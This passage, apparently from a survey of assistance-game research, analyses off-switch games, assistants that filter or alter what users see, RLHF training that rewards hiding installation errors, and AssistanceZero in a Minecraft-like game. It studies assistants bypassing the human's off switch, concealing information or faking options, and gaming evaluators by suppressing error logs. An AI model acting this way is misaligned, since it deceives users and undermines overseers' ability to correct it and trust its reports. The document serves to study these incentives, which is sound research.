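| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, which earns the pair an average of 1.

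Then she learns to read the whole version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −2, but she now agrees on version 1.1, where it is 0.5. If the assistant has code A, waiting would change the outcome only on version 1.0, where she would refuse even though code A is worth 1. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking. If it has code B, it waits, because her refusal on version 1.0 avoids the loss of 5. The average payoff is now 4/3, and the assistant waits half as often as before.

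If the assistant had to keep waiting with both types, the better-informed human would earn 7/6. That is more than she earned when she could read only one digit, so her new knowledge is valuable under either rule. Forcing the assistant to wait subtracts 1/6 from her payoff. In the original file game, a similar rule would subtract 3/4.

Making the assistant less informed can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at some risk of adding new ones. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and only the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. All six combinations are equally likely:

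| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart acts alone when there are many bugs and otherwise waits, so that an expert can refuse, and the pair earns 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" acts alone in both cases and accepts the occasional loss of 1. The pair then earns 5/3, and the assistant waits a third of the time instead of two thirds.

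Garber and colleagues explain both examples in the same way. The players' observations limit the sets of states in which they can make the action happen. Better information adds new sets, and the best of these may require more waiting or less. In the variant of the file game, the ideal pair would run the code only where it has positive value. The better-informed pair comes closer to this than before, since it runs the code everywhere except in the case worth −5. No policies could do this while she saw only the first digit.

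### Waiting as a one-bit message

If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can learn from being asked. In the original file game, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. The inference is useless there, since she would refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 even without it.

In the game with two coins, a human who infers nothing from a request expects the action to be worth 0.5 whichever side her own coin shows, so she always agrees, and the pair earns 0.5. Suppose the players instead agree beforehand that the assistant acts alone when it sees heads and asks when it sees tails. She can then infer from a request that the assistant's coin shows tails, so she agrees only if hers shows heads, and the pair earns 0.75.

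A request conveys this message only because the assistant sometimes acts without asking. If it always asked, the human would learn nothing from the request and the payoff would fall back to 0.5. The opposite code, in which the assistant acts alone on tails, works equally well, so the players must also agree on which code to use.

### Adding free messages

Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk to the game, in which each player sends one message from a fixed list before anyone acts. A longer list never lowers the best payoff, because the players can ignore the extra messages. If the assistant's list has at least as many messages as it has possible observations, it can tell the human exactly what it saw, and in some optimal pair of policies it always defers by waiting. If the human's list is long enough to do the same for the human's observations, there is an optimal pair in which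 the assistant never waits.

Shorter lists are less predictable. Suppose there are four versions of the operating system and three types of code, with all twelve combinations equally likely:

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Version 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Version 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Version 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The human sees the version and the assistant sees the code. The best policy for the assistant depends on how many messages it has:

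| Messages | What the assistant does | How often it waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (so it can report nothing) | Waits with every type | 100% | 5.00 |
| 2 | Reports X or Y and waits; runs Z without asking | 67% | 6.58 |
| 3 | Reports the type and waits | 100% | 6.92 |

With a single message, the human agrees only on version 4, because on every other version she risks a loss of 20. A second message is most valuable for telling X from Y, which leaves no separate message for Z. If the assistant had Z, sent the message for Y and waited, she would agree on versions 2 and 4, for a total payoff of 18. Running Z on all four versions gives a total of 19, so the assistant stops asking about Z and runs it.

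Garber and colleagues prove the proposition with slightly different payoffs. On the same scale, their code Z is worth 2 on version 3, instead of 3. They overlook that, with two messages, a pair in which the assistant always waits ties with the pair they describe. Raising Z's payoff on version 3 to 3 breaks the tie, so the proposition still holds. With the payoffs used here, the gain from not asking is small, since an assistant with two messages would earn 6.50 by always waiting. The loss of deference can be much larger. If Z is far more common than X and Y, and the stakes with X and Y rise in proportion, the assistant with two messages hardly ever waits.

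They also prove that shortening the human's list of messages can make the assistant wait less. In their example, it waits in 40% of cases when she can send a one-bit message and in 20% when she can send none, while the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1. Waiting less often doesn't mean avoiding shutdown more often in this example. The assistant acts without permission in 20% of cases when she can send a message, but never when she can't, because it then switches itself off whenever it doesn't wait.

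### A human who reads nothing into being asked

To play her part in an optimal policy pair, the human has to know the assistant's policy and draw the right conclusion from each request. Finding such a pair is also computationally hard, because deciding whether any pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the assistant's request. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other.

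The odd effects on deference remain after this change. In both the variant of the file game and the bug-fixing game, the human's optimal answers are the ones she would give anyway based on her own observation, so the assistant's best policy stays the same. The examples therefore don't depend on the players using a subtle code.

What does change is the value of information. Better information for the assistant still never hurts, because a human who ignores it is simply part of its environment, and Blackwell's theorem for a single decision maker applies. But better information for the human can now lower the payoff:

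| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Version 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can tell only whether she has version 3. When she doesn't have it, running the code is worth 0.25 on average, so she agrees. The assistant waits for her decision when it has code A and switches itself off when it has code B, and the pair earns 0.5. If she can also tell version 1 from version 2, she refuses when she has version 2, because running the code is then worth −0.5 on average. The assistant can no longer get her to agree to code A in that case, and the payoff falls to 1/3. A human who understood that a request meant code A would agree on version 2, and the pair would earn 0.5 again. If the human doesn't make that inference, an assistant that could choose what she sees would have a reason to show her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance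 Games* examines this incentive.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, quantifies the loss from such misunderstandings. The game's interface is like the one in *The Oversight Game* (2025), where an AI system either acts or asks, and a human who is asked either trusts it or steps in. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this. She values the grab at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is unsound, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsound. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot foresees that she would let it go ahead, it grabs the item without asking and brings down the stack.

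If both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she would stop it at once. The robot puts the chance that its operator would lose from the accident at 50%, so asking when the shelf is unsafe is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The shelf is unsafe 30% of the time, so the shared understanding is worth 96 per job. With that understanding, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would lose from the accident exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, however unlikely she thought an unsafe shelf was. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or so rare that each one is informative.

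This failure occurs partly because the robot can only act or ask, and can't decline the job. In Garber and colleagues' game, it could switch itself off, which would be better than acting unless the other kind of operator stood to gain more than 840 from the grab.

Repetition also helps. In Tong's example, each grab from an unsafe shelf has a 90% chance of causing a visible accident, and a grab from a sound shelf never causes one. The operator therefore soon learns that a shelf is unsafe, but through an accident. The robot could instead ask every time the shelf is unsafe, even though she ignores the first request. If she takes that request into account from the next round on, the robot loses only one round. Asking is then better than never asking if the chance that the accident would leave her worse off is above 12% divided by the discount factor.

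### Whether the loss of deference matters

Garber and colleagues give two reasons for concern when the human is bypassed in an optimal pair, even though such a pair earns the most by definition. First, designers should know when an assistant has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is a good thing. Second, the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. They suggest reading it as the function closest to what she acts to maximise.

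On that reading, the second reason is weaker than it seems. If the function describes how she acts, it also describes how she uses the off switch, so waiting for her answer would not recover the missing preferences. Deference protects her only if she can act on something the assistant's payoff function omits when she decides whether to use the switch.

Suppose she can. In the original file game, say that running legacy code on version 2.0 actually costs her 10, because it erases a document she needs, while the assistant still believes the cost is 1. The assistant keeps running legacy code without asking, and her average falls from 1.75 to −0.5. Always waiting would help her little, because she can't tell which type of code it has, so she would refuse everything and earn 0. If the assistant told her the type and then waited, she would earn 2. If the true cost were 6, she would still earn 0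 from an assistant that always waited, but 0.5 from one that ran legacy code without asking.

She may also care about being consulted for its own sake. The game can't represent this, because its payoff depends only on the state and on whether the action happens. In the original file game, the assistant acts alone half the time, and a rule that it must always wait lowers the average payoff by 0.75. She would want the rule if each unrequested run bothered her by the equivalent of more than 1.5 in payoff. She wouldn't have to choose if the assistant reported the type of code and always waited, since she would be consulted every time and still earn 2. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later adapts this game, also lets the assistant send messages, and uses them to define the assistant's truthfulness.

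Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their results also apply to players with optimal policies, and a learning algorithm that doesn't find those policies may behave differently.

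## Assistants that withhold observations from the people they help

Unlike the players in the previous section's off-switch game, real assistants often control what the other party observes. For example, a chatbot that searches the web may read many pages and show its user only a summary. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025), Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell asked whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user would ever have a reason to show her less than it could.

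### A game in which the assistant affects what she sees

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) adds observations to CIRL:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω_H, Ω_A}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Ω_H and Ω_A are the sets of observations that the human and the assistant can receive. O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A) is the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state s′ and the players' latest actions, a_H and a_A. Each player sees only its own observation. Because O depends on the assistant's action, the assistant can sometimes change what the human sees without changing anything else. As in CIRL, only the human knows θ, and both players receive the same reward.

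In general, a POAG is as hard to solve as a decentralised POMDP. The efficient methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require that only the human has private information, so they don't apply here.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the human a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense, whatever action she took. For example, a robot that blocks a camera while it works is interfering only if it could work equally well without blocking the camera.

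Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because it need not give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, or has a calibrated prior over its possible policies, she can treat the assistant as part of her environment and apply Bayes' rule. Her beliefs then stay calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain without making her systematically wrong. Few users of a real assistant have even a calibrated prior, so this reason for not calling it deception often fails outside the model.

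An optimal assistant sometimes chooses to let the human see its failures. Suppose it has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The assistant can switch logging on first, so that the human sees a success or failure message. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a message, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a message, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on.

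Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant has no private information when the human could work out everything it knows from her own observations. They prove that in every game with such an assistant, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions (Theorem 4.2). If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, each interfering action can be replaced with its more informative equivalent. The human then sees more, but she knows exactly when the assistant would have interfered, so she can add the missing noise to her observation herself and act as she did in the original pair. The new pair therefore has the same expected reward as the original and is also optimal.

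### Hiding software versions to pass on information

The proof fails if the assistant knows something the human doesn't, because she can no longer tell when it would have interfered. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a human who asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The list shows her which versions are available, and only the assistant sees which are compatible. It cannot speak to her, but it can remove any version from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version and receives a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

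The best assistant removes every incompatible version from the list it shows the human. If six versions are available and two are compatible, she would pick a compatible one a third of the time from the full list and every time from the filtered list. Each removal is an interfering action, because she learns less about availability from a list with gaps than from the full list. An assistant that never interferes always shows the full list, which gives her no information about compatibility. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore includes interference (Proposition 4.4).

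The two players don't need to agree on a code, since the human can assume the list is complete and pick anything on it. But she would then falsely believe that the missing versions are unavailable. This doesn't harm her in the game, because the game ends with her choice. It could harm her later, for example if she told a colleague with different software that the version he needs does not exist.

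If the assistant could tell her which versions are compatible, it would have no reason to edit the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that any POAG with an added channel from the assistant to the human has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action (Theorem 4.5). The theorem requires the channel to have a separate message for everything the assistant might observe. A channel with too few messages can have unexpected effects, as Garber and colleagues found for deference.

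Emmons and colleagues think that interference remains relevant in practice, even though most assistants can send text, for two reasons. The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort, but people need both to read them. The theorem also requires the human to understand each message reliably and act on it, and Emmons and colleagues expect that people and assistants will sometimes fail to understand each other. A filtered list gives the human no extra messages to read or interpret, which is presumably why software so often hides options that don't apply.

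### Single actions and whole policies

The version list example seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts a rational decision maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by evaluating the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions.

Removing version 4 from the list, considered as a single action, only destroys information. But a human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns from the filtered list which available versions are compatible. She loses only the knowledge of which incompatible versions are available. The full list shows her every available version but doesn't show which ones are compatible. Neither list is more informative than the other, because adding noise to either one cannot produce the other.

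A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some time step, another way of choosing actions would have had the same effects on the state and reward but given a more informative observation to a human who knew the assistant was using it. The filtering policy interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

An assistant can interfere with a human's observations and still leave her better informed. Suppose her thermometer displays a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. If it always writes its best estimate, every action it takes interferes with her observation, but if she knows the policy, she learns more than she would from the original display.

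The policy-level definition also covers ordinary physical actions. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, visibly trying the handle would show this to the human without changing the door, so not trying the handle can count as interference.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal policy pair without policy-level interference (Theorem 4.7). The proof again relies on the human adding any missing noise herself. Because there may be infinitely many policies, repeatedly switching to a more informative one might never end. The proof therefore goes through the time steps in order and, at each one, picks the optimal option for the assistant that minimizes the expected entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the human's belief about the state. A more informative option would lower the expected entropy further, so none can exist.

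The theorem extends the rule about free information to two players who share a reward, but it gives little reason to trust an assistant whose policy the user doesn't know. The user sees a list with gaps, and the policy-level definition assumes that she knows the rule that produced them. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that even the action-level definition can give odd results. It may count hiding the computer's Linux version as interference even if the user already knows it.

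### Altering a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere because the human knows something useful to it, the reverse of the version list example. Suppose she needs to run a job on a computer cluster and can choose between two machines. Each machine has either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from Intel or AMD. She cares a little about the brand and a lot about GPU versus CPU. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

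Today both machines have CPUs, one from each brand. If she sees this and picks the brand she likes, the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of the machines appears to have GPUs. Her choice then reveals whether she prefers GPUs, although she ends up with her preferred brand only half the time. The right machine is worth 1 today and 10 later. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the averages are:

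| What she sees and does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the true machines and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Sees an altered choice and picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sees the true machines and uses her pick as a code for GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sees the true machines, picks her favourite and tells the assistant what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The third row shows why this game doesn't contradict Theorem 4.2. The assistant has no private information, and there is an optimal pair without interference. But in that pair, when neither machine has GPUs, she must pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They say a human acts naively if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice does not affect the state. In every optimal pair for a game like this, either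 she does not act naively or the assistant interferes at both the action level and the policy level (Proposition 5.2).

A channel from the assistant to the human doesn't help, because the human is the one who has the missing information. If both can send messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she acts naively, taking what she sees at face value, and the assistant never interferes at either level (Theorem 5.3). She can state her preference, as in the last row of the table, and the assistant has no reason to edit lists because it can send messages too.

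Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with a single decision to make could just ask the person what she prefers. Their argument is about assistants that make many decisions, where asking every time would be a burden. But if her preference about GPUs is stable, one question would cover all later jobs, so the case for faking a choice is weaker than the case for filtering a list.

It is also harder to distinguish from deception, since the assistant shows her a machine that does not exist. The defence based on calibrated beliefs still applies if she knows the policy, because she then knows that the GPU machine might not be real. She loses nothing by choosing as if it were, because sometimes it is. A user who doesn't know the policy ends up with a false belief that the assistant gave her on purpose.

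### Leaving out the stakes for a human who makes mistakes

A third reason to interfere arises when the human makes errors, even if neither player has any private information. A user has to run a command with one of two flags (options). One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, and all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual page ("man"), which gives the exact values, or a short summary ("tldr"), which identifies only the better flag. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

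Either page tells a perfect decision maker which flag to choose. A Boltzmann-rational human, however, picks the better of two flags that differ by d with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). At β = 1, her expected rewards are:

- full page: ½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.7311 ≈ 3.86
- summary: 4 × 0.9820 ≈ 3.93

The assistant should therefore show her the summary. Emmons and colleagues give two reasons, that the longer page is more likely to be misinterpreted and that extra information can make a decision less clear-cut. The formula includes only the second, because this human reads both pages perfectly. When she learns from the full page that little is at stake, she picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. With the summary, she can't tell when a choice is unimportant, so her error rate is always about 2%.

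The advantage depends on how reliable she is:

| β | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The two pages are equally good at a β of about 0.77. Below that, she makes so many mistakes that she does better knowing when a choice is worth 7 and concentrating on it. In general, withholding information never helps if β is small enough, but it helps at large β if the information concerns only how much better the best option is. (The printed statement of this second result reverses the inequality, as its proof shows.) In this example, the gain from the summary is at most about 0.09, and it falls to 0.003 by β = 5.

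Multiplying all the rewards by a number affects the human's choices in the same way as multiplying β by it, so for every β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere (Proposition 6.3). Messages don't remove this incentive, because neither player has anything to tell the other. The incentive depends heavily on the Boltzmann rule, and the paper includes no experiments with people. If people misjudge important choices as often as trivial ones, the assistant gains nothing by hiding the stakes.

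### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game that combines private information with human error. The human chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value to her is their sum. She sees only the first attribute, while the assistant sees the second attribute of some products. The assistant cannot send messages, but it can hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using the attribute she sees and inferring nothing from which products are missing.

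For simplicity, the researchers fixed the number of products the assistant hides. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second attributes, counting any it cannot see as 0.5. Hiding a poor product passes on some of what the assistant knows, but it also removes a product whose first attribute the human might have liked. The researchers ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting, varying β from 0.01 to 100 and letting the assistant see the second attribute of anywhere from none to all five of the products.

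The averages in the limiting cases follow from the rules of the game:

| | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless human, assistant sees none | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| Faultless human, assistant sees two | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| Faultless human, assistant sees all five | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 |
| Random human, assistant sees two | 1.000 | 1.052 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.208 |

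"Faultless" here means that the human always picks the product with the highest first attribute she can see. The simulations showed the same pattern. An assistant that sees nothing the human can't has no reason to hide anything, in line with Theorem 4.2. The more the assistant sees that she can't, the more it should hide, up to a point.

Hiding observations helps the human less than reporting the hidden attributes could. If the assistant could report all five second attributes and the human used them perfectly, she would get about 1.477 on average, compared with 1.417 from the best amount of hiding.

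The last row is the most troubling for oversight. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four products and leave her one, which makes the choice for her. In the original off-switch game, an assistant that rates its human's judgement as poor bypasses her. Here it can do so while she still appears to be choosing. If the assistant wrongly believed that a faultless human chose at random, it would hide four products from her too, lowering her average from 1.333 to 1.208.

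### When training rewards what looks good

The assistants discussed so far interfere with the human's observations for her benefit, because their reward is the one she actually receives. RLHF instead trains a system towards whatever people prefer when they compare its behaviour. If they see only part of what happened, they prefer what looks good to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the consequences.

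In their model, the AI system sees the whole state, while the human evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened from these observations and makes Boltzmann-rational comparisons based on expected value under that belief. The training method treats her comparisons as if she had seen the whole state. If each state always produces the same observation and she makes unlimited comparisons, training selects the policy with the highest apparent value, meaning the value she would expect on average from what she sees.

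Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both measured against the policy that is truly best for the human. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better to her than that policy would, and she overestimates its value by more on average. In overjustification, she underestimates the system's value by less on average than she would that policy's, but its true value is lower. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to discuss next steps. They prove that a policy selected by training must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest apparent value (Theorem 4.5). The same problems affect direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

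Their main example again involves installing CUDA. The AI system first installs the drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, try to install CUDA with error messages logged, or try with them suppressed. A success adds 10, and the log shows it either way. A failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the system hides it. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, so an evaluator who sees that log has to judge how likely it is that the system hid a failure.

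| | True value, 50% chance of success | How it looks if she suspects a hidden failure at 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | How it looks if she suspects a hidden failure at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, the true value of hiding errors is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0. But when she sees the silent log, she gives equal weight to a hidden failure (worth −5 in total) and an early stop (worth 1), so she values it at −2. On average she values the policy at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, and training selects it over honest logging, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Honest logging would win only if she were more than five sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

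This suspicion causes trouble in the second case, where installation rarely works and the system should stop after the drivers. If it stops, the log shows no further output, which she distrusts. Training therefore leads the system to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the errors as proof that it is hiding nothing, a behavior called overjustification.

The evaluator misjudges the policy because her suspicion doesn't match what the system actually does. If she knew that it always hid its errors, she would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value the policy at 3.0. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the apparent value equals the true value if she knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Emmons and colleagues assume similar knowledge when they argue that interference need not be deceptive.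 The incentives still differ, however, because their assistant turned logging on since it gained only if the experiment worked, whereas the RLHF system gains whenever the log looks good.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One possible fix is to give the learning method a model of what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. Lang and colleagues prove that her comparisons then determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, which is the set of all changes to the values that would leave every comparison the same (Theorem 5.2).

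In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the system can learn only their average value, 10, from her feedback. Values of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed would also fit that feedback, and a system that learned those values would suppress errors. More comparisons would not help, because she cannot tell the two cases apart.

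Lang and colleagues tested the repair with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting, as it did in the one where the method failed. That failure was the first case in the table above, where the system kept hiding errors. When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values (Theorem 5.4).

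Later work has broadened this diagnosis. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever evaluators are significantly uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that sees only noisy observations of a hidden state and has to learn how that state changes. Errors in the learner's model of these changes cause errors in its belief about the state, which distort the reward it infers from people's comparisons.

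The repair also requires someone to specify the evaluator's belief about entire sequences of states, which is not how people think. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe her belief through features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. Her rating is then a sum over all features, where each contributes the strength of her belief that it was present times how much she likes it. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated hand hovered in front of the ball, and people who watched the video sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could infer that people like grasping, and not reward the hovering hand.

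Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes in, across everything she sees, can be added and scaled to produce every combination that can really occur. The learner can use a richer list of features than hers if some linear map translates it into hers in a way that matches her beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such a list, because researchers already use linear maps to extract human-readable features from them. They leave testing this preliminary proposal to future work.

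## Assistance games solved by trained neural networks

Researchers calculated the strategies of almost all the assistants described so far, but exact calculation works only for very small games. For larger games, they can use reinforcement learning, which means letting neural networks play many times and adjusting them towards whatever earned more reward. This method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy pair, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what the trained players will do.

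### Questions without words

In an early experiment of this kind, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained two networks together on a grid of 25 squares containing ten objects of two kinds. A player collected an object by entering its square. Each object collected added 1 to both players' reward if it was of the target kind and subtracted 1 if it wasn't. Each game lasted ten steps. Only the network in the human's role knew the target. The players could not send messages, and the assistant received no rewards until the game was over, so it had to learn the target by watching the other player move.

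On new layouts, the pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for the informed player alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the target. With a penalty of 0.4 for each move by the informed player, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In one of these games, the assistant inferred the target from the informed player standing still.

Other behaviours appeared when the players could see only the squares next to them. The assistant followed the informed player until a move revealed the target, then went off to collect objects. In another variant, the assistant already knew the target in half of the games, so the informed player had less reason to volunteer the information. An assistant that didn't know the target moved into the informed player's view. The informed player then moved until an object came into view, and took one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting.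 Woodward and colleagues interpret this as a question and an answer, although nobody had programmed either.

Ten people then took the informed player's role, averaging 4.2 with a trained assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistant went for the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. In the remaining games the average was 4.7, about the same as for two networks. Woodward and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the networks having adapted too closely to each other during training. In one variant, for example, a pair tended to open every game with a step in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

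### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a much larger assistance game, set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The human and the assistant place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and θ is the house the human wants. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

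The human sees the house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks, both players' positions and who last changed each block, but not the blueprint. The players can't talk, so the assistant can learn about θ only by watching her build, as in CIRL. The assistant needs to know little about the house to help dig its foundation, but much more to add the final decorations.

The reward for each step is

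R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where d is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to finish the house. Each correct change earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.) If the assistant thinks an empty cell should contain brick with probability p, placing a brick there is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A guess therefore pays only if it is more likely right than wrong, unless it also has some later benefit.

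This was too hard for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The shared reward was also noisy because it depended on the human's moves too. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own moves and adding a training signal for correct blocks. They warn that training with such a reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

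### Predicting, then planning

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, which determine the next position and the result. But in an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ, which the assistant cannot see.

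AssistanceZero's network has four outputs. The first two, as in AlphaZero, suggest moves for the assistant and estimate the reward still to come. The third predicts the human's next move. The fourth gives a probability for each of the ten block types in every cell, and these probabilities serve as the assistant's belief about θ.

A full belief would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities, whereas the network produces only 11,000. Because the reward adds up cell by cell, these are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single move. They can't express links between cells, such as the knowledge that the walls are either all brick or all wood. But the network updates its predictions after each move, so placing one brick can change its predictions for a whole wall.

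To look ahead, the assistant picks a move for itself, samples a likely move for the human, and estimates the reward of the two as

Σ R_H(s, a_H; θ) p(θ | h′) + Σ R_A(s, a_A; θ) p(θ | h)

The sums run over possible goals. R_H and R_A are the parts of the reward due to the human's move and the assistant's move, and h and h′ are the histories before and after the moves. As in CIRL, only the human's move is evidence about θ, so the assistant evaluates her move using the belief it would hold after seeing that move, and evaluates its own move using its earlier belief.

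The researchers know the true house during training, so they can penalise the network for giving the correct block a low probability. The average penalty is smallest when the predictions equal the Bayesian belief for the simulated human and the training houses. The network therefore learns to approximate this belief without applying Bayes' rule. If a real person builds differently from the simulated human, the network's predictions may be wrong.

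With a simulated human that imitates people, AssistanceZero did much better than PPO on houses that neither had seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

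The assistant did equally well when the researchers turned off its lookahead after training, so its advantage came from what it had learned rather than from extra computation during play.

### Choosing a simulated human

Training requires far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed realistic simulated humans. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player helping. They then compared models that maximised reward, models that imitated the recordings, and models that combined the two by looking for rewarding moves but favouring those a person would be likely to make.

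| Simulated human | Error in predicting people who build alone (lower is better) | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

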